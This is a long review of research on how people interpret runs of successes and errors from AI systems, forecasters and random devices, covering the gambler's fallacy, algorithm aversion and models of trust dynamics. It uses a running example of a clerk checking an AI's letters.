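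Reversal was stronger when participants had to choose an outcome. At most 32% of those judging the 50% cage predicted that a streak of any length would continue. The choice format also produced reversal after short streaks from every source. After two identical outcomes, between 23% and 34% of participants predicted a third, regardless of what they knew about the rate. The fixed-rate cage therefore differed from the other sources only after longer streaks. Accepting or rejecting the next output is more like choosing an outcome than rating its probability, so an overseer who has to do this may be more inclined to think after two errors that a good output is due.

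Before they could start, participants had to answer questions correctly, including on the fact that the machine put every ball back, so their choices did not simply reflect a misunderstanding of the cage. Yet when Rao and Hastie asked how people had made their choices, 30% of those judging the 50% cage described some form of balancing out. Rao and Hastie suggest that mathematics lessons may be part of the reason, because these lessons often introduce probability with coins, dice and marbles and teach that a random sample should represent the population.

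Age, time pressure and the way past outcomes are presented seem to matter too. Studies that Rao and Hastie reviewed found that very young children mostly expect streaks to continue, and that the gambler's fallacy appears in elementary school and peaks among college students. Adults take longer to predict a reversal than a repetition, and predict repetition more often when hurried or distracted. Barron and Leider found a weaker gambler's fallacy when people saw past roulette outcomes all at once than when the outcomes appeared one by one.

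People differ even in the same situation. When the rate was unknown, between 7% and 20% of Rao and Hastie's participants went against the majority and gave lower probabilities to longer streaks. *Biases in casino betting* (Sundali and Croson, 2006) reports behaviour consistent with both the hot hand and the gambler's fallacy among real roulette players, with large individual differences. An average is therefore a poor basis for predicting one overseer's reaction.

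### What remains of the agency explanation

Rao and Hastie conclude that people mostly update their estimate of an uncertain base rate, and that there is no convincing evidence that intention has an extra effect. The results for the stock support this conclusion, because people treated it much like the analyst and expected its streaks to continue, even though a stock has no intentions. The best evidence for an effect of agency is the high estimates for the analyst when there were three possible rates, but the differences from the cage and the stock fell just short of statistical significance. These differences also disappeared when participants chose an outcome instead of giving a probability.

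Uncertainty about the rate, in the sense of lacking information, can't be the whole explanation either. When Rao and Hastie fixed the rate at 50%, participants had the same information about all three sources, but they expected long streaks to continue only for the analyst and the stock. Rao and Hastie suspect that people took 50% as an average for these two sources, as if the analyst, for example, worked hard in some years and slacked in others. People couldn't interpret the cage's rate this way because its contents couldn't change.

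If they are right, agency matters mainly because people believe that an agent's success rate can change. This would also account for Burns and Corpus's salesman, who might be getting better at selling. It fits less well with the coin whose streaks people expected to continue when they watched the person tossing it. A tool could produce the same expectation if people thought it could break. On this view, an overseer's expectations after a run depend less on whether the AI seems to have a mind than on whether its error rate seems fixed. If a company advertises an AI as "95% accurate", some overseers might think of the error rate as fixed, like a cage with five bad balls in a hundred, while others might think of it as an average over good and bad days.

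These experiments differ from an overseer's work. Rao and Hastie used sequences of only eight outcomes and rates centred on 50%, whereas an AI in use may make errors much less often. They also showed participants more long streaks than chance would produce, which gave some reason to doubt the stated rate. Participants faced no financial or other consequence for a bad prediction, so the results may not carry over to someone who is responsible for the next wrong letter.

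### Real streaks in skilled performance

For decades, researchers treated belief in the hot hand as a mistake because Gilovich and colleagues had found no sign of the effect in basketball records. In 2018, Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed that the original analysis had underestimated real streaks because it selected shots according to what came before them.

Three tosses of a fair coin are enough to show the problem. For each possible sequence, we can calculate the share of tosses right after a head that are also heads. Two of the eight sequences, TTT and TTH, have no toss after a head. For the other six, the share is 1 for HHH and THH, 1/2 for HHT, and 0 for HTH, HTT and THT. The average is 2.5/6, or about 42%, although every toss has a 50% chance of heads.

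This happens because each sequence counts equally in the average, however many tosses it contributes. HHH contributes two heads after a head but counts no more than HTT, which contributes one tail. Gilovich and colleagues had similarly calculated how often each player scored after a streak. They took the lack of a clear increase to mean that there was no hot hand, when chance alone should have produced a decrease. After correcting for this bias, Miller and Sanjurjo found substantial streaks in the original shooting data and in two later replications.

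Even the corrected comparison may understate how much a player's ability varies. A player in poor form sometimes scores three times in a row, and a player in good form sometimes misses, so the last few shots only roughly indicate a player's form.

The same bias could mislead someone who studies an AI's errors. Suppose an AI makes independent errors in 20% of letters, and the clerk has many records of twenty letters each. If the clerk calculates how often an error follows an error in each record and then averages the results, the expected figure is about 16%. An AI whose errors clustered slightly could therefore appear to make independent errors. Adding up the counts from all the records before dividing largely removes the bias.

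The correction also means that fans who expect a basketball player's streak to continue are at least partly right, though they may exaggerate the effect. Whether overseers are right to expect an AI's streaks to continue depends on how its errors arise, and the evidence on tasks and long conversations shows that this varies between systems.

### When the source may have changed

Following a streak can be sensible even when it has no effect on the next outcome. Burns (2003), in *When it is Adaptive to Follow Streaks*, demonstrates this with two basketball players whose shots are independent. Let their success rates be *x* and *y*, let *b* be the first player's usual chance of getting the ball, and let *h* (from 0 to 1) be how strongly the team favours whoever has just scored. Over two shots, this preference adds

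*h* × *b*(1 − *b*) × (*x* − *y*)²

to the expected number of hits. The gain is never negative, because the player who has just scored is more likely to be the better one. It can be very small, however. With success rates of 60% and 40%, and *b* and *h* both at one half, the gain is 0.005 hits.

Streaks become more useful when success rates can change. Burns gives the example of a player too injured to shoot properly. The player starts missing at once, while the career average hardly changes. The same applies to an AI that breaks after an update.

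Burns therefore predicted that people would be more likely to expect a streak to continue if they saw its source as variable. He asked 216 students to compare the stocks of a large, established company and a small, new one, and 94% thought the large company's price would be more stable. When both stocks had risen for six months, 60% of the students picked the small company as the more likely to rise in the next month. When both had fallen for six months, only 32% did. In both cases, most students thought the more variable stock was more likely to continue its run. Because they had to choose between the companies, the result doesn't show how likely they thought either stock was to continue its run.

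In a 2005 paper, Cade Massey and George Wu studied how well people detect a change of state, which they called a regime shift. They found that people pay close attention to the signals in front of them and too little to the system that produces those signals, a tendency they called "system neglect." People make too little allowance for how often the system changes and how reliable each signal is, so they tend to overreact when changes are rare and signals are noisy, and to underreact when changes are common and signals are clear.

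The clerk could make either mistake after three errors in a row. Suppose one AI gets 20% of letters wrong when sound and 40% when faulty, and its chance of a fault before the run was only 1 in 1,000 because nothing about it had changed for months. Three errors raise that chance to just 0.8%. Suppose another AI gets 5% wrong when sound and 40% when faulty, and its chance of a fault before the run was 10% because it had a major update the night before. The same three errors raise that chance to 98%. A clerk who put the chance of a fault at about one half in both cases would worry far too much about the first AI and not enough about the second.

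## The same record attributed to an AI, a person and dice

People could class an AI with a bingo cage or with an investment analyst. It is a machine, like the cage, but few people know its error rate, and the companies that sell it advertise its skill. In December 2025, Herold and colleagues reported an experiment in which they showed 900 people, recruited online, the same records of success and failure. One group believed the records came from an AI, another from human forecasters and a third from dice.

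### How the experiment worked

The researchers first collected real outcomes. They told ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot whether a stock had risen or fallen on each of five trading days, then asked whether it would rise or fall on the sixth. They gave the same task to non-experts recruited online. They simulated the dice rolls and counted a roll as a success if it exceeded a threshold chosen in advance.

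In the main experiment, participants saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes, one sequence at a time, and decided whether to "count on" the ninth outcome being a success. They knew that each sequence came from a single forecaster or threshold, which might change for the next sequence. One randomly chosen answer earned them 75 pence if it was right. The researchers dropped the fastest and slowest 5% of participants, which left 810: 274 in the AI group, 261 in the human group and 275 in the dice group.

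The AI and human groups read the same instructions except for the name of the source, so any difference between the groups must come from the label or from chance. The dice group read about rolls instead of stock forecasts, so its instructions differed in more than the label.

Each sequence had two partners, its inversion and its time reversal. Inversion swaps successes and failures. With 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, 11110101 becomes 00001010. The number of successes falls from six to two, but the outcomes switch at the same points. Time reversal turns 00000101 into 10100000, which still has two successes but now ends in five failures.

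Everyone judged all the partners, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers across partners. They called the change in a person's answers between mostly successful and mostly failed records a reaction. It would be 1 for someone who counted on success after every mostly successful record and never after a mostly failed one, and 0 for someone who ignored the record.

### Good records and bad records

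Half of the sequences contained five or six successes, and the other half two or three. The table shows how often each group counted on a success next. The percentages follow from the average reactions and the average number of times each group counted on success.

| Source | After a mostly failed record | After a mostly successful record | Average reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 38% | 68% | 0.296 |
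| AI | 24% | 80% | 0.560 |
| Human | 21% | 81% | 0.608 |

The main regression gives similar predictions. The probability of counting on success rises from about 40% to 65% for dice, and from just over 20% to about 80% for both the AI and the human.

People responded more to the record when it was attributed to an AI than when it was attributed to dice. A bad record therefore lowered their expectations of the AI more than of dice, and almost as much as of a person. The AI label did not make people more hopeful or more wary in general, since each group expected success about half the time over all 24 sequences.

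These figures are shares of people, not probabilities. If everyone thought success had a 51% chance after a good record and 49% after a bad one, and answered with the likelier outcome, the reaction would be 1. The experiment can therefore show that more people followed the AI's record than the dice's, but not how strongly any of them believed in it.

The dice group's answers are also the hardest to justify. If each threshold from one to six was equally likely, then by Bayes' rule the chance of another success is 30% after two successes in eight rolls, 40% after three, 60% after five and 70% after six. The best answer is always to predict the more common outcome in the record, which would give a reaction of 1. The dice group's reaction was only 0.296, although the record was their only evidence about the threshold.

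For the forecasts, the record was probably much less informative. Five days of rises and falls are almost useless for predicting the sixth, so a forecaster with six hits out of eight had most likely been lucky. Participants nevertheless followed the records of the AI and the human more closely. Going with the majority was harmless here because both answers were about equally good. Trusting such a record would matter more if an overseer stopped checking an AI after six lucky outputs.

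### When the failures come last

The time reversals tested whether the order of the outcomes mattered. In the dice group, moving the successes to the end of a record lowered how often people counted on another success by 0.136 on average. In the AI and human groups, the change was close to zero, and the two groups did not detectably differ.

The figure for dice combines four pairs of mostly successful sequences and four pairs of mostly failed ones. The successful pairs alone gave −0.126, so the failed pairs must have averaged about −0.146. People were thus about 15 percentage points more likely to count on a success when four or five straight failures came at the end of the dice's record than when the same failures came first. This is the gambler's fallacy, since each threshold was fixed.

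For the AI, a run of failures at the end hardly affected people's expectations beyond the number of failures in it, and if anything made them slightly more hopeful. In the regression, moving the successes to the end lowered the odds of relying on the AI by about 18%, compared with 57% for dice.

An insurance clerk who read an AI's record this way would ignore that the three errors came last, which is the best clue if the AI broke after the seventeenth letter. However, the experiment doesn't show what people do in that situation. None of its mostly successful sequences ended in more than one failure, so participants never saw a good forecaster start to fail. The success rates were all between 25% and 75%, far below the 95% of the clerk's AI. Participants may have been less alert to a change because they knew the sequences were unrelated and saw only eight outcomes of each.

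Their task was also easier than an overseer's because the screen marked every outcome as a success or a failure, while the clerk has to read a letter and find the error. Less was also at stake. A participant lost the same 75 pence for wrongly counting on a success as for wrongly expecting a failure, but for the clerk, a missed error may be far more serious than an unnecessary check.

### How human is "quasi-human"?

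Herold and colleagues conclude that people treat AI as "quasi-human", meaning they see it as more intentional than dice but less so than a person. The evidence is strong for the difference from dice but much weaker for the difference from a person.

The average reaction to a good record was 0.560 for the AI and 0.608 for the human, a difference of about half an answer over twelve pairs of sequences. The gap between the AI and dice was more than three answers. To test the smaller gap, the researchers gave each participant one score and compared how the scores ranked in the two groups. The difference was not significant in this test (*p* ≈ 0.19), but it was clear in the regression, which used every answer separately (*p* < 0.001).

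The rank test deserves more weight here because the regression allows for some people being more optimistic than others, but not for some responding more strongly to a record. If people differ in this second way, as they almost certainly do, the regression treats each person's 24 answers as more independent than they are and overstates how certain the gap is.

The rank test can't rule out a small gap, though. In *Belief reactions to sequential AI predictions*, the plan they registered before the experiment, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) calculated the smallest difference a test with 300 people per group could reliably detect. A randomly chosen member of one group would have to react more strongly than a randomly chosen member of the other about 57% of the time, where 50% means no difference. The final groups were slightly smaller, so the test could easily have missed a weaker effect.

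The word "intentional" is also a problem because the researchers didn't ask participants whether they thought the AI had intentions, only about their expertise in AI and their worries about its risks. They inferred the belief from the pattern of answers, which other beliefs could also produce. Participants might simply have thought that a person or an AI can be good or bad at forecasting, while dice have no skill.

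The stock in Rao and Hastie's experiments has no intentions. When participants didn't know the base rate and had to choose the next outcome, the share who expected a streak to repeat was 14 percentage points lower for the bingo cage than for the stock. The gap between the cage and the analyst was 10 points and not statistically significant. Herold and colleagues' participants went with the majority of the record 65% of the time for dice, 78% for the AI and 80% for the human, so the gap between dice and AI was 13 points, about the same as between the cage and the stock. The two experiments used different sequences, so the match is rough, but it shows that a gap of this size doesn't require a belief in intentions.

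The dice result is harder to reconcile with the base-rate explanation, which holds that people expect runs to continue when they don't know the rate. If that were right, people should have learned from the dice's record much as they did from the AI's, because the threshold was unknown. They did learn something, since Herold and colleagues found that the most common answer to each sequence was the same whatever the source, and the label changed only the size of the majority. But the dice group learned much less than the others and expected reversals.

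One possible reason is that people assumed the dice had fifty-fifty odds, although they didn't know the threshold. Rao and Hastie cite earlier work suggesting that people expect a random device to produce each outcome equally often, even when they know little about its base rate.

An exploratory analysis by Herold and colleagues suggests the same. They scored participants on probability questions, trick questions that reward reflection, and beliefs about coin tosses. In the dice group, people with above-average scores responded to good and bad records much as the AI and human groups did. Much of the gap between AI and dice may therefore come from how less numerate people think about dice, rather than how people think about AI. However, both high and low scorers in the dice group still expected a reversal and were less likely to count on success when the successes came late.

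Calling a forecaster an AI rather than a person makes little or no difference to how people read a short record of its forecasts. The human forecasters were ordinary volunteers, so it is unknown whether people would also read an AI's record as they would an expert's.

### Choosing a source after good or bad results

In the second stage, participants learned how many of their 24 answers had been right. They then chose whether an AI or a human should supply one last sequence, on which a correct answer earned 40 pence.

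The researchers varied the results without lying to anyone. For 23 of the 24 sequences, their data included one case where a success came next and another where a failure did, so they could pick real cases in which the most common answer was right for half of the participants and wrong for the other half. In the AI group, people averaged 16.5 correct answers in the favourable version and 8 in the unfavourable one. The table shows how many then chose the AI.

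| Source in the first stage | Chose AI after poor results | Chose AI after good results |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 84% | 79% |
| AI | 47% | 65% |
| Human | 88% | 75% |

Good results made people more likely to stay with their source, by 18 percentage points in the AI group and 13 in the human group. The difference between the two effects was far from significant, so there is no sign that people are more likely to leave an AI than a person after bad results. But according to the registered plan, the study could reliably detect only shifts of about 15 points or more, so this test could have missed all but a large difference.

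The results also covered the participants' own answers, not the forecaster's, so someone with eight correct answers out of 24 might blame either the AI for being unpredictable or their own judgment. People who chose the AI didn't necessarily think it was accurate. Participants earned money by guessing whether a forecast would succeed, so a forecaster that always failed would have been as useful to them as one that always succeeded.

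Experience with an AI seems to have mattered more than the results. About 82% of people who had seen only dice or only human forecasts chose the AI, compared with 57% of those who had just seen an AI's forecasts. The records contained equal numbers of successes and failures, which may have disappointed people who expected more from a machine. The dice and human-forecast groups chose the AI equally often, which is evidence against another possible explanation, curiosity about the unfamiliar source. If curiosity explained the gap, people who had seen human forecasts should also have chosen the AI more often than people who had seen dice.

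In another experiment, Germann and Merkle (2023), in *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, let young adults tie their pay to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. The participants cared about returns but had no strong preference between the human and the algorithm. If people follow results this closely, the "human" or "algorithm" label should matter most when they have few results to go on.

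### Other experiments that change the source

Several experiments keep the behaviour or the task the same and change what people believe about its source, but they don't measure what people expect to happen next.

In *Algorithm Credulity* (Chevrier, Corgnet and colleagues, 2024), participants received the same faulty advice on a prediction task from either an algorithm or a human. They followed it more often when it came from the algorithm, which cut their expected earnings by 13%. The researchers suggest that people find erratic advice more believable from an algorithm, perhaps because they assume it follows a method they can't see. A clerk who assumes this might take a strange sentence in an AI's letter for a policy detail and leave it uncorrected. Herold and colleagues' participants could not make this mistake because they saw only whether the forecasts had succeeded, not the forecasts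 themselves.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) also compares an AI with chance. Some participants faced a predictor described as an AI and others a random generator. The experiment measured the choices people made when they knew about the predictor, so it is more relevant to belief in an AI's foresight than to how people read its errors.

How a source is described can also change how people read a streak when no AI is involved. An earlier study by Powdthavee and Riyanto found that people would pay for predictions of plainly random events after a short streak of correct ones. In *When Transparency Fails*, Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024) told some of their 750 participants how the predictions of fair coin tosses were made. This weakened the belief that a successful streak would continue, but the effect was much smaller when the payment for a prediction became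 a donation. Explaining how an AI produces its outputs might similarly make an overseer less impressed by a lucky run, but the benefit may depend on what else is at stake.

Labels may also affect people's judgments less as they see more of a source. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants watched a person and a robot make a series of choices and judged how confident each was. They judged the robot more confident, mostly in the early trials, and the gap narrowed most among those who had watched the person first. Confidence is not the same as accuracy, but the pattern suggests that a label affects an overseer's judgment more in the first week with an AI than after several hundred letters.

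## How trust falls after errors and how it recovers

Herold and colleagues found no evidence that people turn away from an AI faster than from a person after poor results. Other researchers have argued that people forgive machines less than they forgive each other. If they are right, the clerk would lose more trust in an AI than in a colleague after three wrong letters in a row.

### The perfect automation schema

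People may judge machines harshly for errors because they hold a perfect automation schema, which combines two beliefs. The first, called high expectations, is that an automated system will work almost perfectly. The second, called all-or-none thinking, is that a system either works or is broken, so a single error is reason to give up on it. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues describe all-or-none thinking as low forgiveness after a failure.

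High expectations alone can make people look unforgiving. In the earlier calculation, one error raised the probability of a fault from 1% to 7.5%, because the clerk expected a sound AI to get 5% of letters wrong. If the clerk had expected only 0.1% to be wrong, the same error would have raised it to 80%. The clerk uses Bayes' rule correctly in both cases, so learning the AI's real error rate would be enough to correct the overreaction. Learning that rate would help less if the clerk thought that any error means the AI is broken.

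*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues, 2015) introduced a questionnaire that measures the two beliefs separately. People tended to answer its questions about the same belief inconsistently, so Gibson and colleagues wrote a new version. Answers to the new questions were more consistent, but they were only about as good as the old ones at predicting whether people found a system trustworthy, intended to rely on it and endorsed its use.

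In two studies with a simulated robot and a third with F-16 pilots, whose aircraft have an automatic system for avoiding the ground, people with higher expectations of the machine trusted it more. All-or-none thinking had no such relationship with trust in general. But it should matter most after a failure, so it could still affect trust then.

### People who see an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments in which people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the largest, 1,036 people online predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Some first saw ten of the model's forecasts next to the correct ranks, others made ten forecasts and saw how far off they were, and the rest did both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's next forecast or their own would decide a bonus of up to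 a dollar. On average, the model's forecasts missed by 4.3 ranks and people's missed by 8.3.

*Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data from this experiment, gives the number of people in each group who chose the model.

| What people saw first | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| No forecasts | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Only their own forecasts | 60% (157 of 261) |
| Only the model's forecasts | 44% (111 of 253) |
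| Both | 42% (106 of 255) |

Overall, 57% of the people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, didn't make people less likely to choose their own forecasts. Even people who had seen the model forecast better than they did were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't seen its forecasts.

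High expectations explain part of the loss of trust. The model got 6 of the 50 states exactly right, but people who had seen no forecasts expected 30, and those who had seen only the model's forecasts expected 15. Expectations don't explain all of it, though. Among people who thought the model would get more states exactly right than they would, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

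Participants' choices also did not match their confidence ratings. People who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own rated their confidence in the model at 3.36 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.90, yet 58% bet on themselves. Similarly, a clerk might admit after a week of AI errors that the AI writes better letters, and still go back to writing them without it.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In most of their experiments, however, the human forecaster was the participant, who had a lifetime's experience of their own judgment and so had less to learn from a few forecasts. In one experiment, 354 people instead chose between the model and a stranger. Seeing the forecasts lowered average confidence in the model by about 0.4 points and in the stranger by about 0.2, although the stranger's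 errors were larger.

People's beliefs about learning may explain why a model's error lowers trust more than a person's. Participants in a study by Dietvorst and colleagues rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and the model as better at weighing information consistently. If people think a colleague will learn from a mistake and a machine won't, they have more reason to expect another error from the machine. These ratings were exploratory, so they don't show that the belief caused participants' choices.

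### Later tests of algorithm aversion

The airline experiment repeated an earlier one with 410 people. Dietvorst and colleagues ran it because some similar studies had given weaker results, and they found the effect again in the larger sample. *Reproducing the original findings* arrives at the same figures, so a mistake in the calculations is unlikely. However, it uses data from the same participants, so it adds no new evidence about how people react to errors.

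Studies of whether people generally prefer humans to AI have had mixed results. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. This is compatible with the airline experiment, where most people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts chose the model.

*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) combines 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, with a standardised effect of 0.27. Otherwise they preferred humans, with an effect of 0.50. Someone who has just seen an AI make several mistakes may no longer think it is more capable than a human, so errors could turn appreciation into aversion. The meta-analysis doesn't test how preferences change after an error.

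Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked participants to judge whether five answers to economic questions were correct. Some participants believed human economists had written the answers, and others believed AI chatbots had. Participants did not systematically favour the answers attributed to humans. This is good evidence against a general dislike of AI in that task, but we can learn little from it about how people forgive errors, because participants judged the answers without first seeing either source fail.

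Antoniou also describes work by Dietvorst and Bharti that may explain why small errors matter so much. They suggest that people care much more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one than about the difference between a bad forecast and a very bad one. Such a person will drop an algorithm once it seems unlikely to be nearly perfect, and take a chance on a human who is less accurate on average but might get the answer exactly right.

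Companies can apparently reduce the aversion. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments, found that attempts to do so had an average effect of 0.23, which is usually considered small.

### Lower trust without less forgiveness

After an error, people may trust an AI less than a person because the error lowered their trust in the AI more, or because they trusted the AI less to begin with.

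Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, separated these possibilities with a simulated medical X-ray task. Participants received support supposedly from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The support was perfect at first, then contained errors, then was perfect again.

Participants trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least. For all three, trust grew while the support was perfect, fell after the errors and recovered when the support improved. Forgiveness did not differ between the three. Rieger and colleagues conclude that people have an imperfect automation schema, meaning they expect an AI to make some mistakes.

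Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, because an experiment can miss a small effect. But this result is more consistent with the ranking of trust than the perfect automation schema is. If people expected machines to be nearly perfect, they should have trusted the AI, before it failed, at least as much as the expert.

The ranking also shows that "a person" is too vague a comparison. Antoniou cites Turel and Kalhan's tests, which found an unconscious bias against AI that was stronger when people compared AI with human experts than with people like themselves. An insurance company that replaces its most experienced letter writer with an AI should therefore expect less trust than one that replaces a trainee, even if clerks forgive errors equally in both cases.

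### When the algorithm is the usual choice

Most comparisons of humans and algorithms involve jobs that humans normally do. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) suspected that people might simply be harder on whichever option is less familiar.

In the first experiment, 594 people read about a college that screened applications using either an admissions officer or an algorithm. They were told that the usual method had been in place for ten years, that 85% of the field used it, and that the system depended on it. They then learned that, in a test, either the officer or the algorithm had missed 16 of 30 students who later failed to graduate. In the second experiment, 605 people read about a factory inspection that missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

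Participants rated how serious the mistake was and how much it worried them, each from 1 to 6, and Tariq and colleagues averaged the two ratings. The researchers also asked participants whether a human or an algorithm should do the job in future.

| Task and usual method | Rating of the algorithm's mistake | Rating of the human's mistake | Still recommended the algorithm after it erred | Still recommended the human after they erred |
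|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, human | 5.01 | 4.23 | 11% | 55% |
| Admissions, algorithm | 4.91 | 4.60 | 19% | 18% |
| Loudspeakers, human | 5.36 | 4.68 | 6% | 48% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithm | 5.16 | 4.93 | 31% | 7% |

Making the algorithm the usual method removed the bias against it for admissions recommendations and reversed that bias for loudspeakers. People still judged the algorithm's mistakes more severely than a human's, but the gap in ratings shrank from 0.78 to 0.31 for admissions and from 0.69 to 0.23 for loudspeakers.

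The ratings are a better measure of forgiveness than the recommendations. Participants read that the system depended on the usual method, so they might have recommended keeping the method because replacing it sounded risky, even if they didn't forgive its mistakes. They also read only the total number of errors and didn't work with either method, so the experiments can't show how trust changes from one error to the next.

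If unfamiliarity is a large part of the problem, clerks should become more tolerant of an AI's mistakes once everybody in the industry has used one for years, even if its error rate stays the same. A human colleague who made the same mistakes might then start to look like the risky option.

### A humanlike appearance

People might also forgive a machine more readily if it resembles a person. In three experiments reported in *Almost human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) gave participants increasingly unreliable advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. Trust fell less when the source was more humanlike, an effect they called trust resilience, and greater uncertainty made the difference larger.

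The differences largely disappeared when the sources also tried to repair trust in a humanlike way. What a source says after an error may therefore matter as much as how human it looks. This could be relevant to chatbots, which may have no face but can apologize fluently.

*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, a 2024 replication, found little evidence of the effect. Sixty participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, they guessed alone, saw an agent's suggestion, rated their trust and made a final choice. The agents were a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and their reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50%, then zero. Trust declined differently across the agents, but none clearly kept people's trust as its advice got worse.

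This replication could have missed a modest effect. It used only about six words for each agent at each level of reliability, and an agent that is always wrong would probably lose people's trust whatever it looked like. Still, the two results together give little reason to rely on a humanlike appearance to protect trust.

It is also doubtful that such protection would help an overseer. Trust resilience is useful when an AI has had a few unlucky errors, but harmful when its error rate has risen, because the clerk will then over-trust it.

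### How far each error moves trust

A single rating at the end of an experiment can't show how trust changed along the way. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a classic experiment in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant and rate their trust after every trial. A pump failed twice. Trust grew slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each failure.

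Yang and colleagues tested whether this pattern holds when failures are common. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and later took a 40-trial memory test. On each trial they picked which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

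The researchers measured the change in trust by subtracting the previous rating from the new one:

Trust adjustment(*i*) = Trust(*i*) − Trust(*i* − 1).

| Participant's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
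| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

A failure lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. Trust should therefore hold steady when the aid is right about three times out of four, fall when it is right less often and rise when it is right more often. The average ratings after the last trial are consistent with this, at 57 for the aid with 70% reliability, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

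The loss of trust also depended on an error's consequences. When participants' initial answer was right, a bad recommendation lowered trust in the aid by 5.0 points if they followed it and ended up wrong, but by only 3.7 if they kept their answer. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, since the recommendation was equally wrong in both cases. A clerk with the same bias would lose more trust in an AI over a wrong letter that reached a customer than over one caught in time, although both letters provide the same evidence about the AI.

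Participants also gave the aid more credit for a good recommendation when they had been wrong themselves (1.9 points, compared with 1.2 when they had been right). So an overseer may hardly notice that the AI got a letter right if they could easily have written it themselves.

### Trust as a beta distribution

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned these patterns into a mathematical model. They describe trust after task *i* with a beta distribution, the same tool that statisticians use to estimate an uncertain error rate. Here, though, *α* grows with successes and *β* with failures, so the average represents trust:

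trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*).

Each success adds *w*ˢ to *α*, and each failure adds *w*ᶠ to *β*. The starting values of *α* and *β* represent what the person already thinks of automation. All four numbers can differ from person to person.

Suppose the clerk starts with *α* = 8 and *β* = 2, which gives a trust of 0.80, and weights failures two and a half times as heavily as successes (*w*ˢ = 1 and *w*ᶠ = 2.5). The clerk then sees seventeen correct letters and three wrong ones.

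| After | *α* | *β* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No letters | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Seventeen correct letters | 25 | 2 | 0.93 |
| First error | 25 | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| Second error | 25 | 7 | 0.78 |
| Third error | 25 | 9.5 | 0.72 |

Experience makes trust more stable in this model. The first error here lowers trust by 0.08. If it had come in the first letter, it would have lowered trust by twice as much, from 0.80 to 0.64. This stability is sensible if the AI stays the same, but it could make an experienced clerk slow to notice that an update has broken the AI.

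Trust recovers slowly. After the third error, the clerk would have to see 94 correct letters in a row to get back to 0.93. If successes and failures had equal weight, 38 would be enough.

Even when successes and failures have equal weight, a failure moves trust *α*/*β* times as far as a success, because errors are more informative when they are rare. At a trust of 0.75 this ratio is three, about what Yang and colleagues observed. Their result therefore doesn't prove that people overreact to failures, at least if a trust rating works like a probability.

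Guo and Yang's estimates of the weights are better evidence of a real bias against failures. Their data came from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after each one. For most participants, the weight on failures, *w*ᶠ, was larger than the weight on successes, *w*ˢ. These people's trust settles below the machine's reliability, however long they use it. If the clerk's AI got 95% of letters right forever, the clerk's trust would approach only 0.88.

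The model predicted participants' trust with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Its predictions relied partly on each person's own ratings, which it received for the first ten trials and then once every ten trials. When it received a rating only every 25 trials, the typical error rose to 0.085.

The model also fit some people better than others. Guo and Yang called the people who followed it Bayesian decision makers. They called people whose trust swung widely oscillators, and people whose trust stayed low disbelievers. Four participants almost always reported very low trust. A run of errors can hardly lower a disbeliever's trust, because it is already low. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) again divided participants into three types in a larger sample.

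### Trust that fell while reliability rose

In the beta model, trust depends only on how many successes and failures a person has seen. If the clerk's three errors had come first, trust would have dropped to 0.46 and then climbed to the same 0.72 by the twentieth letter. Ignoring the order makes sense only if the AI's error rate is fixed, as Guo and Yang assume.

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, studied an aid whose reliability changed. In each of 300 trials, participants identified the dominant colour in an image after the aid gave a recommendation. For one group, reliability fell from 100% to 50%, and trust started high and fell with it. For another, reliability rose from 50% to 100%, but trust still fell.

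The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, where the experiment took place, reports that trust in the improving aid kept falling through all 300 trials, even after the aid had become perfect. The beta model can't easily explain this, because even if failures counted two and a half times as much as successes, trust should have dropped at first and then risen as successes accumulated.

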